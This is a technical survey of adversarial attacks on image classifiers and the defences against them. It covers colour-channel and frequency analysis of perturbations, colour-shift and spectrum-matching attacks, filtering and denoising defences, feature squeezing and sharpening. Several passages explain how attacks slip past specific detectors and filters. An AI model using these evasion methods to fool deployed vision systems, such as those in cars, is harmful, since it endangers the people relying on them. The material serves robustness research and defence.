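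The distances in the table are harder to trust than their ordering. Converting RGB to YCbCr is linear apart from a fixed offset, so making a perturbation four times as large in RGB should make it four times as large in every YCbCr channel. From the smallest FGSM budget to the largest, the RGB distances grow 3.9-fold but the Y distance grows only 1.3-fold. Something besides the conversion must have affected the YCbCr figures.

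To see what the surplus in Y means, suppose that an attacker changes R, G and B by ±e, choosing each sign independently. The root-mean-square changes are then:

Y: e√(0.299² + 0.587² + 0.114²) ≈ 0.67e

Cb: e√(0.169² + 0.331² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.62e

Cr: e√(0.5² + 0.419² + 0.081²) ≈ 0.66e

If the red, green and blue channels of a pixel change independently, each with a mean squared change of e², the mean squared changes in Y, Cb and Cr are nearly equal. If all three channels change together by e, the whole change goes into Y. Between these extremes, with a correlation ρ between each pair of channels, the mean squared changes are (0.447 + 0.553ρ)e² in Y, 0.388(1 − ρ)e² in Cb and 0.432(1 − ρ)e² in Cr. So if the change is clearly larger in Y than in Cb and Cr, the perturbation tends to push the three channels of a pixel in the same direction.

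In the first row of the table, Y is about 1.5 times Cb and Cr, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3 between channels. For FGSM, two channels of a pixel would then move in the same direction about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the channels agree only weakly.

Pestana and colleagues attribute the surplus in Y, the brightness channel, to what classifiers respond to. Y carries most of an image's shape and texture, and networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, so an efficient attack mainly changes Y. The perturbation is therefore largest in Y, but it may be easier to detect in another channel. Suppose a patch of gravel has a standard deviation of 30 in Y but only 2 in Cb, a colour channel, because it is nearly grey. Independent changes with a standard deviation of 8 in each channel would raise the first to about 31 and the second to about 8.2. The change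 in Cb is far more conspicuous because the gravel has so little natural variation in colour.

### Cleaning or attacking brightness alone

Pestana and colleagues built a denoiser, ResUpNet, that cleans only the Y channel. It adds random noise to Y, passes the result through learned filters, and rebuilds the channel through a series of upsampling blocks. These blocks also receive features that ResNet18, a small classifier pretrained on ImageNet, extracts from the full-colour image. The rebuilt Y is then recombined with the original Cb and Cr. They trained ResUpNet on 40,000 ImageNet photographs, perturbing each batch with FGSM or PGD at a random budget of up to 0.05.

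Without a defence, PGD cut the three classifiers' accuracy from between 72% and 76% to 0.4% or less. Pestana and colleagues plot the accuracy with ResUpNet but give no exact figures. They compared ResUpNet with pixel deflection, which corrupts the perturbation with noise, and with BaRT, which applies a random sequence of five or ten image transformations. ResUpNet did better than both against DDN, and against FGSM and PGD at the two smaller budgets. The FGSM and PGD results were mixed at the largest budget, 0.04.

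Two features of the experiment weaken this result. Pestana and colleagues describe no attack computed through ResUpNet, so the test covers only attackers who do not know about the defence. They also drew five non-overlapping test sets of 5,000 photographs each from the same collection of 50,000 that supplied the training images. Only 10,000 photographs were outside the training set, so at least 15,000 of the 25,000 test images must have been in it. The set used for the main comparison may have included some of them.

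The same paper contains an attack that perturbs only Y. At each step, it computes an ordinary perturbation, converts the image to YCbCr, restores the original Cb and Cr, and converts back. With a budget of 0.004 (about 1 on a 0 to 255 scale), the Y-only version of PGD fooled ResNet50 on 97.7% of images, compared with 80.1% for ordinary PGD.

This gap probably comes more from the ordinary PGD attack than from brightness. Changing Y alone adds the same amount to R, G and B, and that amount never exceeds the budget, so ordinary PGD can make any perturbation that the Y-only attack can. A thorough search over all three channels would therefore do at least as well. The PGD in this comparison also looks weak. At a budget of 0.01 it fooled ResNet50 on 90.6% of images, but elsewhere in the paper PGD with the same budget and photographs reduced ResNet50's accuracy to 0.0%.

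The Y-only attack shows that an attacker can succeed without changing colour. It leaves Cb and Cr unchanged apart from rounding and clipping, so a detector that checks for noise in the gravel's colour would find nothing.

### Saturation

Unlike the two chrominance channels, saturation cannot fall below zero, so a perturbation can raise a grey pixel's saturation but not lower it. Changing (100, 100, 100) by (+8, −8, +8) gives (108, 92, 108) and raises S from 0 to 0.148. If the three signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they differ in three cases out of four, and S rises by the same 0.148 each time. Otherwise, all three channels change by the same amount and the pixel stays grey.

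A perturbation can raise or lower the saturation (S) of a colourful pixel. For (200, 80, 50), S starts at 0.75, and changes of ±8 move it to between 0.70 and 0.80, with an average of almost exactly 0.75. A perturbation should therefore leave the average saturation of a colourful scene about the same, while adding faint colour to concrete, cloud, paper and other grey surfaces.

The channel agreement that produces the Y surplus reduces the colour added to grey surfaces. If any two channels change in the same direction in 65% of pixels, all three do so in nearly half, and those pixels would stay grey. Camera sensor noise also differs between channels and adds colour to grey surfaces, so a saturation detector could flag clean photographs taken in poor light.

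All of this is arithmetic and needs measurements to support it. Pestana and colleagues measured chrominance but did not compare the saturation (S) or hue of clean and perturbed images, and none of the detectors described in the previous section uses either property. A useful test would compare the distribution of S over near-grey pixels in clean, noisy and perturbed photographs.

### Attacks that change colour

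An attacker can also change colour with almost no change in brightness. Changing a pixel's RGB values by (+8, −6, +8) shifts Y by only −0.2 but Cb by 4.6 and Cr by 5.9, within a limit of 8 per channel. Changing blue alone by 8 is even simpler and shifts Y by only 0.9.

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) left the brightness channel, Y, unchanged and shifted the colours slightly relative to it. Their attack follows the gradient of the loss to find a small displacement for each pixel. The pixel then takes its two colour values from the displaced position, blending the four nearest pixels if that position falls between them. The result resembles a badly aligned colour print, in which red from a shirt spills slightly onto the wall behind.

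The attack fooled ResNet50 on 98.1% of CIFAR-10 images and another network, Inception-v3, on 96.1% of photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. A weaker version, with displacements of less than one pixel in each direction, fooled them on 88.8% and 86.8%. Aydin and colleagues had first excluded images with little colour, about 15% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of the competition set. Even if the stronger attack had failed on every excluded image, it would still have fooled the networks on 84% and 87% of the full sets.

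The changes were also hard to see. In a study, 77 participants judged 77.5% of the altered images to be the same as the originals, and 87.0% of identical pairs to be the same.

Aydin and colleagues accept that perturbations computed in RGB are mostly in luminance, but they show that a perturbation does not need to be concentrated there to fool a classifier. Their result also exposes a gap in ResUpNet, which would pass the altered Cb and Cr channels to the classifier unchanged.

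Other attacks recolour whole regions. ColorFool, as Aydin and colleagues describe it, divides the image into meaningful regions, identifies those where people would notice a false colour, and shifts colours without changing lightness, using LAB, a colour space that separates the two. An earlier attack shifts an image's hue and saturation in the HSV colour space. It can lower saturation as easily as raise it, so a rule that flags extra saturation would catch only some of its images.

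*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced ReColorAdv, an attack that applies one function to the colour of every pixel. The attacker sets the function's values at a grid of points in colour space and interpolates between them. To keep the result plausible, the attack limits the size of each colour shift and penalises changing similar colours differently. It cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92.2% to 5.9% in RGB and to 3.0% in CIELUV, a colour space designed to match human perception.

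These changes exceed the usual limit on perturbation size, since the RGB version can shift a channel by about 25 on the scale of 0 to 255. But a uniform recolouring is much harder to notice than separate changes to each pixel. The logic of the neighbour-based detectors also fails here, because all pixels of one colour receive the same change, so a perfectly even patch of sky stays that way.

In *Rethinking the Design of Backdoor Triggers and Adversarial Perturbations*, Jiang, Li and colleagues apply a single colour shift to the entire image. They search for the shift using only the classifier's output probabilities, and report that the attack withstands image compression and other preprocessing. If the shift adds a fixed amount to each of R, G and B, it changes neither the differences between neighbouring pixels nor the SPAM features computed from them, except where values are clipped at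 0 or 255.

### Converting images to greyscale

A defender can remove a perturbation that changes only colour by converting the image to greyscale. In principle, this works completely against the chroma-shift attack, because the original and perturbed images have the same greyscale version. But this also removes colour information that the classifier uses. Aydin and colleagues found that the conversion lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% on the competition photographs.

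Training a classifier on greyscale images from the start may reduce the loss of accuracy. Laidlaw and Feizi's greyscale model scored 88.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 3.9 percentage points below their colour model. They used a different network from Aydin and colleagues, so the two studies' losses are not directly comparable.

Converting images to greyscale gave almost no protection against ReColorAdv, which reduced accuracy to 4.1% for the greyscale model and 3.0% for the colour model. ReColorAdv can alter brightness as well as colour, and the changes in brightness were enough to fool the greyscale model. An ordinary L∞ attack with a budget of 8 reduced both models to 0.0%, as expected, because its perturbation falls mainly in Y. Jiang and colleagues propose a variant that converts the image to greyscale and then recolours it automatically. This would give a colour classifier the kind of input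 it was trained on, but would keep any perturbation of brightness.

Greyscale conversion therefore suits a defender who expects colour-only attacks and can accept losing several points of accuracy. Aydin and colleagues suggest getting around this defence by combining their colour shifts with a conventional perturbation of the pixel values.

### Traces in the frequency spectrum

FeatureLens drew some of its features from the frequency spectrum, and Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, built a detector from nothing else. For each colour channel X of an image N pixels wide and high, they compute the discrete Fourier transform, summing over all pixel positions (m, n):

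F(l, k) = Σ X(m, n) · e^(−2πi(lm + kn)/N)

The magnitude |F(l, k)| measures the strength of a wave with l cycles in one direction and k in the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 magnitudes over its three channels. A simple classifier, either a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) or logistic regression, then learns to separate clean images from perturbed ones.

The perturbations came from AutoAttack, a standard benchmark that combines four attacks. Two are refined versions of PGD. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves the image across a decision boundary, and the fourth, Square, makes random square-shaped changes using only the classifier's outputs. In its standard mode, AutoAttack tries the next attack on an image only if the previous one failed.

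Lorenz and colleagues report a "detection accuracy" of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet at a budget of 8. This is the share of perturbed images caught, so it doesn't count false alarms. The paper also reports F1, which combines that share with the share of alarms that are correct. If half of each test set was clean, the F1 scores imply the false positive rates in this table.

| Budget | CIFAR-10: caught | CIFAR-10: implied false positives | ImageNet: caught | ImageNet: implied false positives |
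|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 4% | 99.3% | 29% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 13% | 91.3% | 45% |
| 2 | 94.7% | 28% | 72.0% | 67% |
| 1 | 77.3% | 41% | 56.3% | 55% |

On ImageNet, even the best row implies that the detector flags more than a quarter of clean photographs. At a budget of 2, the detector is barely better than guessing, but AutoAttack fooled the classifier every time at that budget. An attacker could therefore evade this detector by using a smaller budget, even without knowing that the detector exists. A second version, which also analyses the classifier's internal responses, did much better on ImageNet, with an implied false positive rate of about 5% at a budget of 8.

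Lorenz and colleagues also ran the four attacks separately at a budget of 8. On CIFAR-10, the image-only detector had an F1 of 94 and 91 for the two versions of PGD, but only 64 for Square and 60 for FAB. A detector that flagged every image would score 67 on a balanced test. The spectra of FAB and Square images are evidently much harder to tell from those of clean photographs, which is evidence against a single spectral trace common to all attacks.

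### Why perturbations often look high-frequency

*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) reports that attacks change mostly middle and high frequencies, whether or not the attacker has access to the classifier's gradients. The experiment used 200 CIFAR-10 images and the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes an image as a sum of cosine waves. For each wave, it measured the average relative change:

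|DCT(x′) − DCT(x)| / |DCT(x)|

Dividing by the original coefficient makes changes at high frequencies look larger, because photographs contain so little energy there. If a photograph has a coefficient of 1,000 at a low frequency and 10 at a high one, a change of 8 in both is 0.8% at the low frequency and 80% at the high one. Noise spread evenly over all frequencies would also look like a high-frequency perturbation on this measure. The measure is useful to a defender because a large relative change is easier to notice, but it doesn't show that attacks put most of their energy at high frequencies.

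*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) links the spectrum of a perturbation to the classifier and its training data. It found that an attack with full access to a classifier puts its energy mainly in the frequencies the classifier relies on, and that adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training set, makes a classifier rely more on low frequencies. A detector that has learned the frequency pattern of attacks on an ordinary classifier may therefore miss attacks on an adversarially trained one.

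*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) describes a more direct test, using a version of CIFAR-10 with its frequencies flipped from low to high. When a network was adversarially trained on these images, the spectrum of the PGD perturbations flipped too, and their energy stayed concentrated at high frequencies throughout training. Because the algorithm was still PGD, the change came from the data and what the network had learned from it.

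### Low-frequency and spectrum-matching attacks

Attackers can also choose which frequencies to perturb. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses the fact that the DCT of a perturbed image equals the DCT of the original plus the DCT of the perturbation. An attacker who sets some of the perturbation's coefficients to zero therefore leaves those frequencies of the image unchanged.

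Confining a perturbation to low or high frequencies does little to hinder the attacker. In experiments on vision-language models, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that PGD with a budget of 8 succeeded on 79.0% of 400 samples when confined to low frequencies and on 82.25% when confined to high ones.

Low-frequency perturbations also disturb local structure much less. A wave with an amplitude of 8 and a wavelength of 64 pixels changes the difference between neighbouring pixels by at most 0.8, compared with 16 for the alternating pattern of +8 and −8. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which computes a single perturbation for use on many images, found that low-frequency versions produced visible patches of false colour, while middle- and high-frequency versions produced fainter textures. This visibility is a disadvantage to the attacker only if a person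 looks at the images.

In December 2025, Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published a newer attack, Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP), in IEEE Access. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), IFAP computes a perturbation from the gradient and then reshapes it in the DCT domain to follow the image's own spectrum, so it does not have to choose a frequency band. If the perturbation were 3% as strong as the image at every frequency, it would change a coefficient of 1,000 by 30 and a coefficient of 10 by 0.3. Neither change would stand out, because natural differences between photographs are much larger.

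Doshisha University reports, without giving figures, that IFAP fooled a wide range of classifiers on house numbers, everyday objects and textures such as terrain and fabric, and that its perturbations survived JPEG compression and blurring better than those of earlier attacks. The university also describes a new score for how similar the shape of the perturbation's spectrum is to that of the image. IFAP constrains this property, so a high score confirms that the constraint works but not that a detector would fail.

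A perturbation can match the spectrum of a whole image and still stand out in part of it. Suppose half of a photograph is gravel and half is clear sky. The gravel supplies nearly all the high-frequency energy, so a perturbation shaped only by the overall spectrum could put gravel-like texture into the sky, where neighbour-based detectors are most sensitive. An attacker could avoid this by matching the spectrum block by block. Doshisha University mentions no test of IFAP against either kind of detector.

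## Removing perturbations with filters and diffusion equations

A filter can remove a perturbation so that the classifier still gives the right answer, whereas a detector can only reject the image. This matters for a system such as a self-driving car, which has to act on every frame. The simplest filters rely on fixed assumptions about photographs: neighbouring pixels are similar except at edges, small patches of texture recur, and most of the energy lies at low frequencies. An engineer can use most of these filters without retraining the classifier or collecting examples of the attack.

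An adversarial perturbation does far more damage than random noise of the same size because it is aligned with the classifier's weights. Filtering should therefore work without restoring the original pixels, as long as it shrinks the perturbation or disrupts its alignment enough for the correct class to have the highest score again. Attacks that minimise the perturbation, such as Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, often leave only a small score margin for the filter to overcome.

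### Heat flow that slows at edges

Heat flows from hot to cold until the temperature is even. Treating brightness as temperature and letting it flow in the same way blurs an image, which smooths away a speckled perturbation but also the outlines of objects. Perona-Malik anisotropic diffusion reduces the flow wherever brightness changes sharply. Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019), in *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, give the equation as:

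∂I/∂t = div( c(‖∇I‖) · ∇I ), with c(‖∇I‖) = exp(−(‖∇I‖/K)²)

Here ∇I is the change in brightness from place to place (not the gradient of the loss), and div gives the net flow into each point. The conductance c is close to 1 in smooth areas and close to 0 at edges, and K sets how large a difference counts as an edge. On a pixel grid, each step updates a pixel from its neighbours:

new value = old value + r · Σ c(d) · d

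The difference d is the neighbour's value minus the pixel's own, and r is the rate of flow.

In a row of three pixels with values 100, 108 and 100, both neighbours differ from the middle pixel by −8, so with K = 20 the conductance is exp(−0.16), or about 0.85. With r = 0.25, the middle value changes by 0.25 × 2 × (−8) × 0.85 = −3.4, to about 104.6. In a long row that alternates between 100 and 108, the lower values also rise by 3.4, and a second step brings every pixel to within 0.01 of 104.

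If the row is 100, 108 and 180, the difference on the right is 72 and the conductance is about 0.000002. Brightness therefore flows only to the left, and the middle value falls to about 106.3. Ordinary heat flow, with a conductance of 1 everywhere, would have raised it to 124 and smeared the edge. Anisotropic diffusion keeps the edge sharp, but removes only half as much of the bump as it would if both neighbours were 100.

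Diffusion does not remove a broad shift of +8, because pixels that have all moved from 100 to 108 have no differences between them to drive a flow. It also barely weakens slow waves. The wave in the previous section has an amplitude of 8 and a wavelength of 64 pixels, and 30 steps at this rate reduce its amplitude by only about 7%.

### Median, bilateral and total-variation filters

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. It relies on the perturbation changing a few pixels by a lot, so that most pixels in the window are still correct.

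A bilateral filter takes a weighted average of the window instead. Ratzlaff and Li (2018), in *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks*, write it as:

I′(p) = (1/W) · Σ G_s(‖p − q‖) · G_r(|I(p) − I(q)|) · I(q)

The sum runs over the pixels q in the window. G_s and G_r are bell curves, so a neighbour gets less weight if it is far away or differs greatly in value, and W makes the weights add up to 1. The assumption is that natural images are piecewise smooth (smooth regions with sharp borders) and that perturbations are not.

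Total-variation minimisation looks for a new image z that stays close to the received image x but has fewer ups and downs. For a row of pixels, the standard objective is:

minimise ½ Σ (zᵢ − xᵢ)² + w · Σ |zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ|

For a whole image, the second sum covers vertical neighbours too. The weight w sets the strength of the smoothing. A perturbation that turns four sky pixels of 100 into 108, 92, 108 and 92 raises the total variation from 0 to 48. An edge of height 80 contributes 80 whether it is abrupt or gradual, so blurring it does not lower the total variation. The method therefore assumes that a perturbation makes pixel values rise and fall many times by small amounts.

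The table gives the middle pixel's value in a three-pixel row after each filter. The bilateral filter uses a width of 20 for G_r and does not weight pixels by distance, total variation uses w = 2, and diffusion takes one step as above.

| Filter | 100, 108, 100 | 100, 108, 180 | 100, 180, 100 | 108, 108, 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 102.7 | 129.3 | 126.7 | 108 |
| Median | 100 | 108 | 100 | 108 |
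| Bilateral | 102.8 | 104.2 | 179.9 | 108 |
| Total variation | 104 | 108 | 176 | 108 |
| Anisotropic diffusion | 104.6 | 106.3 | 180 | 108 |

The third row of pixels has one value changed by 80, which resembles an L0 attack. The median filter removes this change completely, while the bilateral filter and diffusion treat it as an edge and preserve it. None of the filters affects the broad shift in the last column.

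Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, found the same strength in real images. On CIFAR-10, a 2-by-2 median filter raised accuracy under four L0 attacks from 0% to between 76% and 88%. Non-local means, which averages similar patches from a wide area, raised it to only 11% to 44%.

### Filters that work on patches and frequencies

BM3D (block matching and 3D filtering) also relies on repetition within photographs. For each small patch, it finds the most similar patches in the surrounding area, stacks them and applies a transform to the whole stack. It then sets small coefficients to zero and reverses the transform. A second pass matches the cleaned patches and uses a Wiener filter, described below, instead of setting small coefficients to zero.

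Suppose eight matching pixels all have the value 100, and a perturbation changes each one independently with a standard deviation of 8. The transform collects the shared value into a single coefficient of about 283 (100 × √8), while the perturbation contributes about 8 to each of the eight coefficients. A threshold of 24 keeps the large coefficient and almost always removes the other seven. This works only if the perturbation differs from patch to patch. Most image classifiers apply the same learned filters at every position, so similar patches might receive similar perturbations, and BM3D would then preserve them as part of the texture.

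The right threshold depends on the strength of the perturbation, so Kherchouche and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict it separately for each colour channel. To make the training data, they filtered PGD images with thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125. For each image, they kept the correctly classified result whose structure was closest to the clean original. The predictor therefore learned thresholds suited to one classifier under one attack, although Kherchouche and colleagues present the method as usable with any classifier.

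A Wiener filter scales each frequency k of the image by a factor between 0 and 1:

G(k) = |X(k)|² / ( |X(k)|² + |R(k)|² )

X is the spectrum of the clean image and R is the spectrum of the perturbation. If the image has a strength of 1,000 at some frequency and the perturbation has a strength of 8, G is almost exactly 1. G falls to 0.61 when the image's strength is 10 and the perturbation's is 8, and to 0.06 when they are 10 and 40. The filter minimises the average squared error if the perturbation has zero mean and is unrelated to the image.

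A defender knows neither spectrum for an incoming image. In *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020) therefore attacked 2,975 training photographs and averaged the resulting values of G into one fixed filter. This requires perturbations to have much the same spectrum from one image to the next, which was largely true for the two networks they studied. Under all four kinds of attack, perturbations computed on ICNet had a grid-shaped pattern in their spectrum, and those computed on FCN had a box-shaped one. Changing how ICNet resizes images internally changed the grid, so the pattern comes from the network's architecture, and a defender would need a new filter for each network.

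A spectrum-matching attack can avoid such a pattern. If its perturbation has 3% of the image's strength, G is 0.999 at every frequency, so the filter leaves the image almost unchanged.

JPEG compression also acts as a filter. It divides the image into 8-by-8 blocks, applies the discrete cosine transform, and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size that is generally larger at high frequencies. With a step of 24, a perturbation that moves a coefficient from 3 to 9 disappears, because both values round to 0. But one that moves it from 10 to 14 grows, because 10 rounds to 0 and 14 rounds to 24. This defence therefore relies on most of the perturbation being small compared with the rounding steps. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which compression at quality 10 out of 100 undid at most 30% of successful FGSM attacks with a budget of 16, even though compression at that quality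 visibly degrades a photograph.

### Results against defence-unaware attackers

Tang and colleagues compared seven smoothing filters on the 39,156 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-152, a large pretrained classifier, had labelled correctly. They perturbed the photographs with 20 steps of PGD at budgets of 0.01 and 0.05 (about 2.6 and 13 on a scale of 0 to 255, if pixel values ran from 0 to 1). With anisotropic diffusion, the classifier labelled 72.2% correctly at the smaller budget and 55.5% at the larger. The mean filter, the bilateral filter and modified curvature motion, which smooths the image as if it were a curved surface, were also competitive. The other three filters, including the median, scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower.

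Tang and colleagues chose not to name a best filter. For each of three filters, they could select more than 20,000 perturbed photographs on which that filter scored 100% and the other two did worse. Accuracy also varied across ImageNet classes, from below 20% to almost 100%. They warn that a researcher could make almost any filter look best by choosing the test images.

The right amount of smoothing varies too. Accuracy rose as the filter got stronger, then fell once smoothing began to destroy details the classifier needed. Tang and colleagues calculated that choosing the best number of diffusion steps for each image, up to 30, would raise the two scores to 83.6% and 70.1%. These are upper bounds, because they count an image as correct if any number of steps gives the right label, and a defender would not know which number to use.

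Two details of the experiment favour the filters. Tang and colleagues tuned them on the same perturbed images they used for scoring. They also stored the PGD images as JPEGs, so compression may have weakened the perturbations before filtering, although accuracy without a filter was still low.

Ratzlaff and Li, like Kherchouche and colleagues, fitted the filter to each image. With settings chosen by hand, their bilateral filter restored the original labels of 94% to 99% of adversarial images across five attacks and three ImageNet classifiers. They then trained a small network to predict the settings, which raised Inception-v3's accuracy under PGD from 0.2% to 71.6%, even though the network's training attacks did not include PGD. Accuracy on filtered clean images was 71.7%, so the classifier and the filter can account for nearly all the remaining errors under PGD.

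BM3D with predicted thresholds achieves the highest accuracy. Kherchouche and colleagues report 98.2% on CIFAR-10 and 69.1% on Tiny-ImageNet under 40-step black-box PGD, compared with 98.5% and 69.2% on clean images. The attacker computed the perturbations on a substitute network and relied on them to fool the real one too. They list no undefended accuracy beside these figures, so some of the perturbed images may not have fooled the classifier even without the defence.

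Their grey-box test is more demanding because the attacker has the real classifier's gradients. The table gives the resulting accuracy. The two Carlini-Wagner rows differ in the confidence margin κ.

| Grey-box attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps | 94.8% | 68.9% |
| FGSM | 88.4% | 67.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 20 | 83.7% | 61.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 75.8% | 60.1% |

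Raising κ from 20 to 50 lowers the defence's performance by about eight points on CIFAR-10. An attacker who knows nothing about the defence can therefore weaken it by pushing the image further past the decision boundary.

Filters help less when the task depends on fine detail. Kapoor and colleagues tested theirs on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, using street scenes from German cities. They measured performance by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area where the predicted and true regions for a class overlap by the total area the two regions cover, then averages the result over classes. The combined Wiener filter raised mIoU on attacked images by about 6 points for ICNet and 3 for FCN, whose clean scores were 67.3% and 48.5%. Kapoor and colleagues plot gains rather than final scores, so it is hard to judge how much of the damage the filter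 repaired. Non-local means did almost as well for ICNet (5.8 points) but gained only 0.6 for FCN. JPEG compression, median filtering and coarser colour values gave only marginal gains.

In *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a learned filter, a small network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. They used it to protect YOLOv5, a detector that draws boxes around objects. Patterned noise, not computed from any gradient, cut the detector's average precision from 0.289 to 0.164, and the filter raised it only to 0.170. On a stricter measure that requires accurately placed boxes, the filter lowered the score slightly, from 0.168 to 0.160. Song and colleagues attribute this drop to lost detail.

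### The cost on clean images

Filters remove fine texture along with perturbations, so clean images lose information too. Ratzlaff and Li's predicted settings reduced Inception-v3's accuracy on clean images from 78.8% to 71.7%. The Wiener filter did much less damage, lowering mIoU by only half a point. Xu and colleagues compared several filters. In their results below, "attacked" is the average over eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet. Reducing colour to 4 bits leaves 16 levels per channel instead of 256.

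| Filter | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: attacked | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 2.3% | 69.7% | 2.8% |
| 5-bit colour | 94.6% | 20.6% | 69.4% | 30.6% |
| 4-bit colour | 93.1% | 44.8% | 68.0% | 52.1% |
| Non-local means | 91.2% | 53.0% | 65.4% | 57.1% |
| Median, 2 by 2 | 89.3% | 77.3% | 65.4% | 68.1% |

The filters that help most against attacks also tend to reduce accuracy most on clean images. The median filter appears to do better on attacked ImageNet photographs than on clean ones only because the attacked set consisted of 100 photographs that the classifier had originally labelled correctly.

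Kherchouche and colleagues avoid most of this loss of accuracy by filtering only the images that their scene-statistics detector flags. If a filter lowers accuracy by ten points on the clean images it is applied to, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of clean images, the overall loss on clean images is only 0.2 points. A later comparison found a false positive rate of 21.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, which would raise the loss to 2.2 points. However, any perturbed image the detector misses reaches the classifier unfiltered. Kapoor and colleagues assume that no detector is available, so they look for a filter mild enough to apply to every image.

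### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues did not recommend any of their filters as a defence on its own. They used them to build a detector called feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's output before and after filtering:

score = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁

Here g(x) is the classifier's list of class probabilities, and the score is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities before and after filtering, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose the probabilities for three classes are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for a clean image, and 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 after filtering. The score is 0.1. If filtering changes the probabilities for a perturbed image from 0.05, 0.95 and 0 to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the score is 1.6.

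The detector runs several filters and keeps the highest score, since different filters suit different attacks. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the clean training images exceeded it. For ImageNet, they combined 5-bit colour depth, a 2-by-2 median filter and non-local means, with a threshold of 1.21. Unlike training the detectors based on local structure, choosing the threshold requires no adversarial images. However, the classifier has to run several times on each input.

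This detector caught 98.2% of successful attacks on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet. The averages for colour images hide large differences between attacks:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| Iterated FGSM | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, all versions | 98.1% to 100% | 91.5% to 100% |

Each figure rests on about 50 images, so the smaller differences mean little. Overall, the pattern reverses that of the steganalysis features, which did best on FGSM and worst on Carlini-Wagner. FGSM makes a relatively large change, which is easy to detect in the pixels but often survives the filter, so the classifier gives the same wrong answer twice. Carlini-Wagner makes a small change that is hard to detect in the pixels, but the filter removes it easily. Ratzlaff and Li also found the small perturbations of Carlini-Wagner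 and DeepFool easier to filter out than those of one-step attacks. Using both kinds of detector would cover the main weakness of each, at least against attackers who don't try to evade them, but would also produce more false alarms.

### Sharpening an image before the attack

Filtering takes place after the attack, but someone who controls an image beforehand can also make it harder to perturb. Liang and Pun (2026), in *Efficient Preemptive Robustification with Image Sharpening*, do this with a classic sharpening formula:

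x_sharp = x + α · (L ∗ x)

The Laplacian operator L multiplies a pixel by 8 and subtracts its eight neighbours, and α sets the strength. This exaggerates the differences that heat flow, or diffusion, would even out. At a straight edge between areas of 100 and 110, each pixel beside the edge has three neighbours on the other side. With α = 0.15, the pixels beside the edge become 95.5 and 114.5, so the contrast across it grows from 10 to 19.

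Liang and Pun sharpened photographs from the 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and then perturbed them using the gradients of ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 10. Against one strong attack, sharpening with α = 0.15 raised the average accuracy of 17 other classifiers from 41.3% to 56.0%. On clean images, it lowered the average accuracy of 18 classifiers only from 95.0% to 94.5%, while sharpening with α = 0.25 lowered it to 93.4%.

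The benefit was smaller in tasks that depend on location. At a strength of 0.25, sharpening raised average mIoU on attacked street scenes from 35.9% to 37.8% under one attack and from 37.8% to 39.5% under another, and raised the average precision of object detectors from 21.5% to 26.0%. Liang and Pun think this is because the attacks in those tests transfer less well between models, and sharpening helps most against attacks that transfer well.

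They attribute the effect to the classifiers' reliance on texture. Sharpening strengthens the texture, which they argue moves the image further from the decision boundary, so an attacker needs a larger change to cross it. They base this argument on earlier studies of texture and on the accuracy gains, but did not directly measure the distance to the boundary.

Sharpening a photograph before sending it can help protect it from tampering on its way to a classifier, and most of the gain remained after JPEG compression. Sharpening does not help a service that receives images directly from attackers, because they can start from any version of the photograph.

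## Restoring images with camera models and generative models

Fixed filters rely on a few simple assumptions about photographs, so they miss some perturbations and remove some of the scene's texture. A model of how photographs are produced includes many more constraints, such as how a sensor samples colour, how its noise behaves, and what fur or asphalt looks like. A perturbation designed only to fool a classifier is unlikely to satisfy them all, so rebuilding the image with such a model should remove more of the perturbation and less of the scene.

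### Rebuilding a photograph through the camera

A camera sensor does not record a full-colour image. Each point on it measures light through a red, green or blue filter, and the filters repeat in two-by-two tiles of one red, two green and one blue, a pattern called a Bayer mosaic. Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, write the raw value at a point as:

raw value = b + n_q + κ · min(e_s, n_d + n_I + e)

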